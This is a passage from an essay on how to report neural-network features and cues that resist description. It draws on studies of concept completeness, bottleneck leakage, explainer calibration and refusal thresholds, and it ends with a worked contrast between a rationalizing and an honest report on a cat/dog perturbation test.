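- examples of pictures that trigger the response, and counterexamples that seem similar but don't;
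- a technical description, such as a band of frequencies or a file of pixel changes, if there is one;
- a plain statement that the researcher looked for a word or phrase and found none that fits.

Adebayo and colleagues measure the effect of a named cue in a way that would suit most reports. They take pictures that lack the cue and that the model assigns to other classes, add the cue, and count how often the answer switches to the class associated with it. They treated a model as relying on the cue if more than 85% of the answers switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% did. This measures the effect of adding a cue, such as a hospital tag on a scan. Removing the tag from scans that already have it is a separate test, and a model that can use several cues may change its answer in one test but not the other.

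Examples are easy to choose badly, because those with the strongest activation look the most alike. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of features in a language model, instead took five examples from each of four levels of activation. Counterexamples matter just as much. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) confirms the label "snowy mountain" for one neuron because 95% of pictures of snowy mountains activated it, but 53% of other pictures did too, which a reader shown only snowy mountains would not guess.

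### Measuring what the named cues leave out

One measure of the unexplained part is how well a program could do with the named concepts alone. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, define the completeness of a set of concepts as

completeness = (accuracy from the concepts alone − chance) / (accuracy of the full model − chance).

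Yeh and colleagues score a set of concepts, each a direction in the model's activations, by how well the model performs using only those concepts. They reduce each picture to its values on the chosen concepts, train a small network to rebuild the activations from those values, and run the result through the rest of the original model. An overall score of 0 means the concepts are no better than guessing, and 1 means they are as good as the full model. The researchers also describe a version for datasets, which leaves the model out.

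The dataset-origin experiments supply figures for a simple ratio of this kind. The image classifier named the right dataset 82.0% of the time, a language model given long captions managed 66.1%, and guessing gives 33.3%:

(66.1 − 33.3) / (82.0 − 33.3) = 32.8 / 48.7 ≈ 67%.

Zeng and colleagues trained a separate model on long captions, and it achieved about 67% of the classifier's advantage over guessing. Because the model was separate, this result doesn't show that the classifier used anything the captions mention.

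The remaining 33% doesn't measure the size of the wordless part either, because the cues overlap. For example, a photograph of a beach has "sky" in its caption and a lot of blue in its average colour. By the same calculation, fine detail alone is enough for 94% of the advantage and average colour for 31%, which together with the long captions' 67% add up to 192%. The captions' share also depends on which models the researcher compares. Short captions give 63%. With the 84.7% that Liu and He reached by training for longer, the long captions give 64%.

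A low completeness score can mislead too. Suppose a light is on whenever exactly one of its two switches is up. Someone who sees only one switch can only guess whether the light is on, so that switch has a completeness of 0, although it is half of the explanation. Yeh and colleagues extend this example to any number of concepts, where leaving out a single one can reduce completeness from 1 to 0. A researcher who finds that the named cues explain nothing may therefore be missing only one cue.

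Intervention tests are needed to find out what the classifier used. It also helps to check how well the captions predict the classifier's own answers, rather than the correct labels. If the captions predicted which photographs the classifier would get wrong, and how, that would be some evidence that it relied on similar content.

### Models with a separate channel for the rest

Some models are designed to keep named cues separate from everything else. In a concept bottleneck model, as *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) defines it, one part of the network predicts named concepts from the picture, and a second part computes the label from those predictions. The list of concepts for a cat might include whiskers and a tail. Because the list is rarely complete, such models are often less accurate than ordinary ones. Many designs therefore add a residual channel, or sidechannel,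 which carries extra numbers from the picture to the label. These numbers need not mean anything to people.

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure how much such a model depends on the extra numbers by replacing them with values that don't depend on the picture and counting how often the answer stays the same. If it stays the same for 600 of 1,000 pictures, the score is 60%, and a standard bound puts the true figure within about 4 points of 60% with 95% confidence. For the other 40% of pictures, the named concepts alone would have given a different answer.

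Unlike completeness, this measures the model's use of the concepts. Debot and Marra point out that a model may ignore concepts that are sufficient in principle. In one of their tasks, models had to add two handwritten digits, and the concepts were the digits themselves, so they contained everything the model needed. Models trained only for accuracy still relied heavily on the residual channel.

Before concluding that no concept fits, a researcher should check whether training encouraged the model to use the concepts. Debot and Marra added a penalty for answers that changed when they switched off the channel. In a model that judged whether a celebrity looked young, many of the largest weights had belonged to nameless numbers. With the penalty, the large weights went to concepts such as grey hair, and accuracy fell only from 84.94% to 84.75%, so most of this model's reliance on nameless numbers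 was avoidable.

The residual channel can also carry combinations of named concepts, including combinations that are easy to put into words. If the second part of the model can only add up weighted concepts, it can't represent a rule like the landing light's, which depends on whether exactly one of the two switches is up. The channel then has to supply the combination.

The opposite problem is leakage, where a named concept carries information that its name doesn't cover. A model that predicts "young" as a number between 0 and 1 can encode other information in the difference between 0.71 and 0.74. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team within "young" because this helps it predict "male". To detect leakage, the paper proposes training one simple classifier on the true values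 of the concepts and another on the predicted values, starting with the concepts least related to the label. If the classifier trained on predicted values performs better, those values contain information beyond the concepts they are named for.

Measuring leakage precisely is harder. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found that the stability of their measure depended on the type of classifier used to estimate it, and they tested it mainly on artificial data. Low leakage can also be a bad sign. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one type of model had leakage of 0.0017, compared with 0.1084 for the leakiest, because it predicted the label from the picture without using its concepts.

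*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers should stop trying to remove all leakage, because nobody can list every concept a task will need. If the list for animals omits scales, a model limited to that list will have trouble with reptiles, and some leakage lets it recover the missing information. The paper adds that if the list is incomplete, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either. This is a good argument about building useful models, and newer designs share its premise. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), for example, describes tests on datasets with some of the concepts left out. But "young" is still not a fair description of a number that also encodes a basketball team. A residual channel is better for a report because it at least keeps the nameless part separate from the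 words.

Ordinary classifiers have no such channel, so a researcher must rely on intervention tests and completeness scores alone and can only estimate the unexplained part.

### Letting an explainer decline

Prompts that ask an explainer for one clear sentence could also let it answer "no description". Some procedures already do something similar by discarding weak descriptions. In *The Birth of Knowledge* (2025), a language model is given texts that activate a feature and texts that don't, describes the difference, and uses that description to sort new texts. If it sorts them too poorly, the researchers exclude the feature from further analysis. The case study with the "snowy mountain" neuron confirmed labels for 32 of 64 neurons, 29 of them with a statistically significant difference between pictures that fit the label and pictures that don't. Reporting the total of 64 is useful because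 a list of 32 good labels would otherwise look like a description of the whole layer.

In the *DECODE* study, Kim and colleagues gave people an explicit category for features whose examples have no coherent pattern. Three experts each labelled a sample of features by hand, and a program extended their judgements to all 16,384. By this count, between 43% and 46% of the features had no coherent pattern. The program's labels were much less reliable than the experts' own, so the percentages are rough. But an automatic rule based on explanation scores did worse at finding such features. On a reference set of 233, it recognized only 10% of those without a pattern and passed 58% of them as well explained. (One of the researchers made the final decisions about the reference set, with a language model's help, so it isn't an independent standard.)

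"No coherent pattern" also differs from "no word for the pattern". One feature in the study responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "static", but not to "state", which had a feature of its own. Anyone can follow that description, but it doesn't match any concept people use. An explainer should have separate answers for a feature that seems to respond to nothing in particular, one whose pattern it can only illustrate, and one with an exact but odd description.

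#### Confidence that means something

An explainer could instead give its best guess with a confidence score. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) uses this kind of format, in which every description has a score and the default target is 0.85. Such a target is useful only if descriptions given 85% confidence are right about 85% of the time.

*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested this on language models that read another model's activations and answer questions about them. The model being read had learned a secret word that it never wrote, so the researchers could check every answer. The four explainers were right between 17% and 65% of the time. Their stated confidence, from 0 to 100, gave no useful signal. One explainer reported 100% both when it correctly named the word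 "blue" and when it gave a wrong answer.

It worked much better to ask the same question twenty times and count how often the most common answer came back. The correct answer, "blue", got 75%, and the wrong answer got 10%. Torrielli and colleagues cite a filter by Bauer and others that drops answers with too little agreement. When the researchers gave the explainers a list of 20 candidate words, accuracy rose further and the confidence became more informative. However, an explainer choosing from a list has to pick a word even if the right one isn't there.

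For image cues, agreement across repeated runs can show whether the explainer is guessing at random, but it can't catch a mistake that the evidence makes likely. The explainer that named a bird instead of the branches might well do so twenty times in a row.

A single yes-or-no decision may also be too crude for a long description. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, studied models that turn activations into paragraphs. From the paragraphs alone, another model could answer 79% to 86% of classification questions about the original text. But for all four released models they tested, the text did not support, or contradicted, more than 75% of the claims. Given activations from a sentence about a singer's real name, one model offered three different wrong names. When Lek and colleagues retrained such models,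 unsupported claims became more common as the descriptions became more useful. An unsupported claim might still reflect something in the network, since the check compares it only with the text. Still, it would make sense for an explainer to judge each claim separately, keeping "this is about a person's real name" and omitting the names.

#### Where to set the threshold

Before choosing a threshold, a researcher should check that the score changes when the description changes, because otherwise no threshold can separate good descriptions from bad ones. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) found in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that many common scores don't change even after massive changes to the concept labels.

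One score is rarely enough to judge a description. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses four, which measure whether (1) examples written from the description activate the feature, (2) strongly activating examples fit the description, (3) other things activate the feature too, and (4) changing the feature changes the model's output accordingly. A feature for the expression "under someone's belt" had the description "belt", which did well on the second and third measures but badly on the first, because most sentences about belts don't activate the feature. The top tenth of features on an older single score did barely better on the first two measures and worse on the third.

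Features from a network with random weights can then serve as a control. A researcher runs the whole procedure on that network and sets the threshold so that, say, only 5% of its features pass. But random features often score about as well as learned ones, as Heap and colleagues found in language models. If the two sets of scores were identical, only 5% of the learned features would pass, and the explainer would decline to explain the rest.

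That would be too strict, because a description of a random feature can be correct. A better control for the description is to score the feature with descriptions of other features. If "curly dense coat" predicts a neuron's activations no better than descriptions of neighbouring neurons do, the explainer should withdraw it.

An explainer that refuses too often leaves out features it could have described. Suppose 600 of 1,000 features have a good short description. A strict explainer publishes 200 descriptions, 190 of them right, and a lenient one publishes 700, 500 of them right. The strict explainer is right 95% of the time but misses 410 of the features it could have described, while the lenient one is right only 71% of the time but misses 100. Someone looking for a dangerous feature might prefer the lenient explainer and check its answers, but someone who will quote a description without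 checking needs the strict one. An explainer that always declines never makes a mistake, so researchers should publish the number of refusals next to the accuracy.

Refusing to describe a feature can also be a mistake. One of the *DECODE* experts rejected the description "missing" for a feature after finding few matches among its examples, then noticed that the examples expressed the idea in other ways, such as "citation omitted". So "no description found" should come with a note of who looked and how thoroughly.

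### Two reports on the same perturbation

Suppose a network sorts photographs of cats and dogs. Testers add faint perturbations to 200 photographs of dogs, and the network now labels nearly all of them "cat". The network's owner asks why. Here is a rationalizing answer, with invented details:

> The network classified the dogs as cats because the alterations made them look more like cats, sharpening the tips of their ears and adding faint, whisker-like lines around the muzzle. Pointed ears and whiskers are among the most reliable signs of a cat. Other factors may also have contributed.

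An honest answer, with invented figures, might read:

> The network labelled altered photographs of dogs "cat" because of faint patterns that the testers could not put into words. The dogs' ears and muzzles had little or no effect. The network correctly labels 95% of ordinary photographs. The testers altered 200 photographs of dogs that it had classified correctly, changing each colour value by at most 2 of 255 steps, and it then labelled 196 of them "cat". After random changes of the same size, it labelled 3 "cat". The testers suspected the ears and muzzle, so they restored both to their original state in the 196 photographs. The network still labelled 171 "cat". When they restored other areas of the same size instead, it labelled 173 "cat". A second network, trained from different starting weights, labelled 118 of the 196 altered photographs "cat" and the other 78 "dog". The appendix shows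 ten of each. Ten people studied 50 pairs of original and altered photographs with the answers marked. In new pairs, they picked the altered photograph 51% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The attached file lists the change to every pixel. The testers did not check whether the same patterns occur in ordinary photographs of cats.

Both answers give a cause. Anyone might propose the first after hearing that a classifier now labelled the dog a "cat". Its writer may well have seen lines near the muzzle in a magnified picture of the changes. But a perturbation covers the whole photograph, and a person who looks for whiskers in speckle will usually find some.

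The restored photographs rule this explanation out. When the testers restored the ears and muzzle, 25 of the 196 answers changed back, but 23 changed back when they restored areas of no special interest. Most of the 25 therefore probably changed because there was less perturbation left, regardless of where it had been removed. Without the second set of photographs, a reader could have wrongly concluded that the ears and muzzle explain 13% of the effect.

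"Other factors may also have contributed" is a weak caveat because it would be true of almost any explanation, and no result could count against it. The honest version gives the number 171 as its caveat instead, and that number could have turned out differently.

The test with ten people supports the phrase "could not put into words" by showing that people couldn't learn to spot the patterns by eye from 50 examples. They might still learn with stretched contrast or more practice, which another tester could try. The second network still labelled 78 photographs "dog", so the result for those photographs may depend on quirks of the first network.

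The honest version is four or five times as long, but an owner in a hurry could read only its first two sentences and still learn more about the network than from the other version.

### Whether readers take any notice

People who ask for a reason may not be satisfied with "faint patterns", and they may skip the caveats. There is some evidence for this worry in the *DECODE* study, where three experts could see a score next to each explanation showing how well it fitted. One disregarded the scores, another said they had little influence, and the third consulted them but never changed a judgement. If specialists ignore such numbers, a busy manager probably will too.

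The order of the material may also have mattered. The expert who wrongly rejected "missing" had read the suggested descriptions before the examples, and later reversed two other decisions made in the same way. The two experts who looked at the examples first did not have this problem. Three people provide only weak evidence, but showing readers the examples before the descriptions takes no extra effort.

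A larger study suggests that explanations do little to help people discover a cue nobody has told them about. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some of the classifiers relied on a planted cue. In half of the conditions, the researchers warned participants that such cues were possible, and in the rest they gave no warning. The table gives the median ratings.

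| What people saw with the predictions | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Nothing else | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, explanations lowered people's rating of the flawed models from 4 to 3, but didn't lead them to clearly reject the models. Only people who were warned and saw scores for named concepts did so. Somebody has to name a cue before it can be scored, so concept scores don't help with a cue that has no name.

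*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, arguing that some explanations may effectively reveal unknown cues. It proposes a way to compare explanation methods on this task, but such a comparison doesn't show that people succeed with them. Adebayo and colleagues also cite a large study by Nguyen and others, in which heat maps of images helped people no more than the most similar training pictures did. That is another reason to include examples in a report, though the ratings in the table show that training pictures alone don't expose a hidden cue.

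None of these studies gave people a report with an explicit statement that no concept fits, so nobody knows how readers would respond to one. They might ignore the statement or lose trust in a trustworthy model. They might also supply a reason of their own, as people tend to do with incomplete explanations. The best way to prevent this is probably to name the reasons readers are likely to think of and report the test results for each. For example, "It was not the ears" rules out a guess that "this explanation may be incomplete" would allow.

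A researcher could test this with the two reports about cats and dogs. One group would read the rationalizing report and another the honest one. Both groups would then predict the network's answers to new photographs, including some in which the researcher had altered everything except the ears and muzzle. Readers of the rationalizing report should expect the network to answer "dog" for these altered photographs. If readers of the honest report expected the same, the objection would be right, and the honest report would need rewriting.
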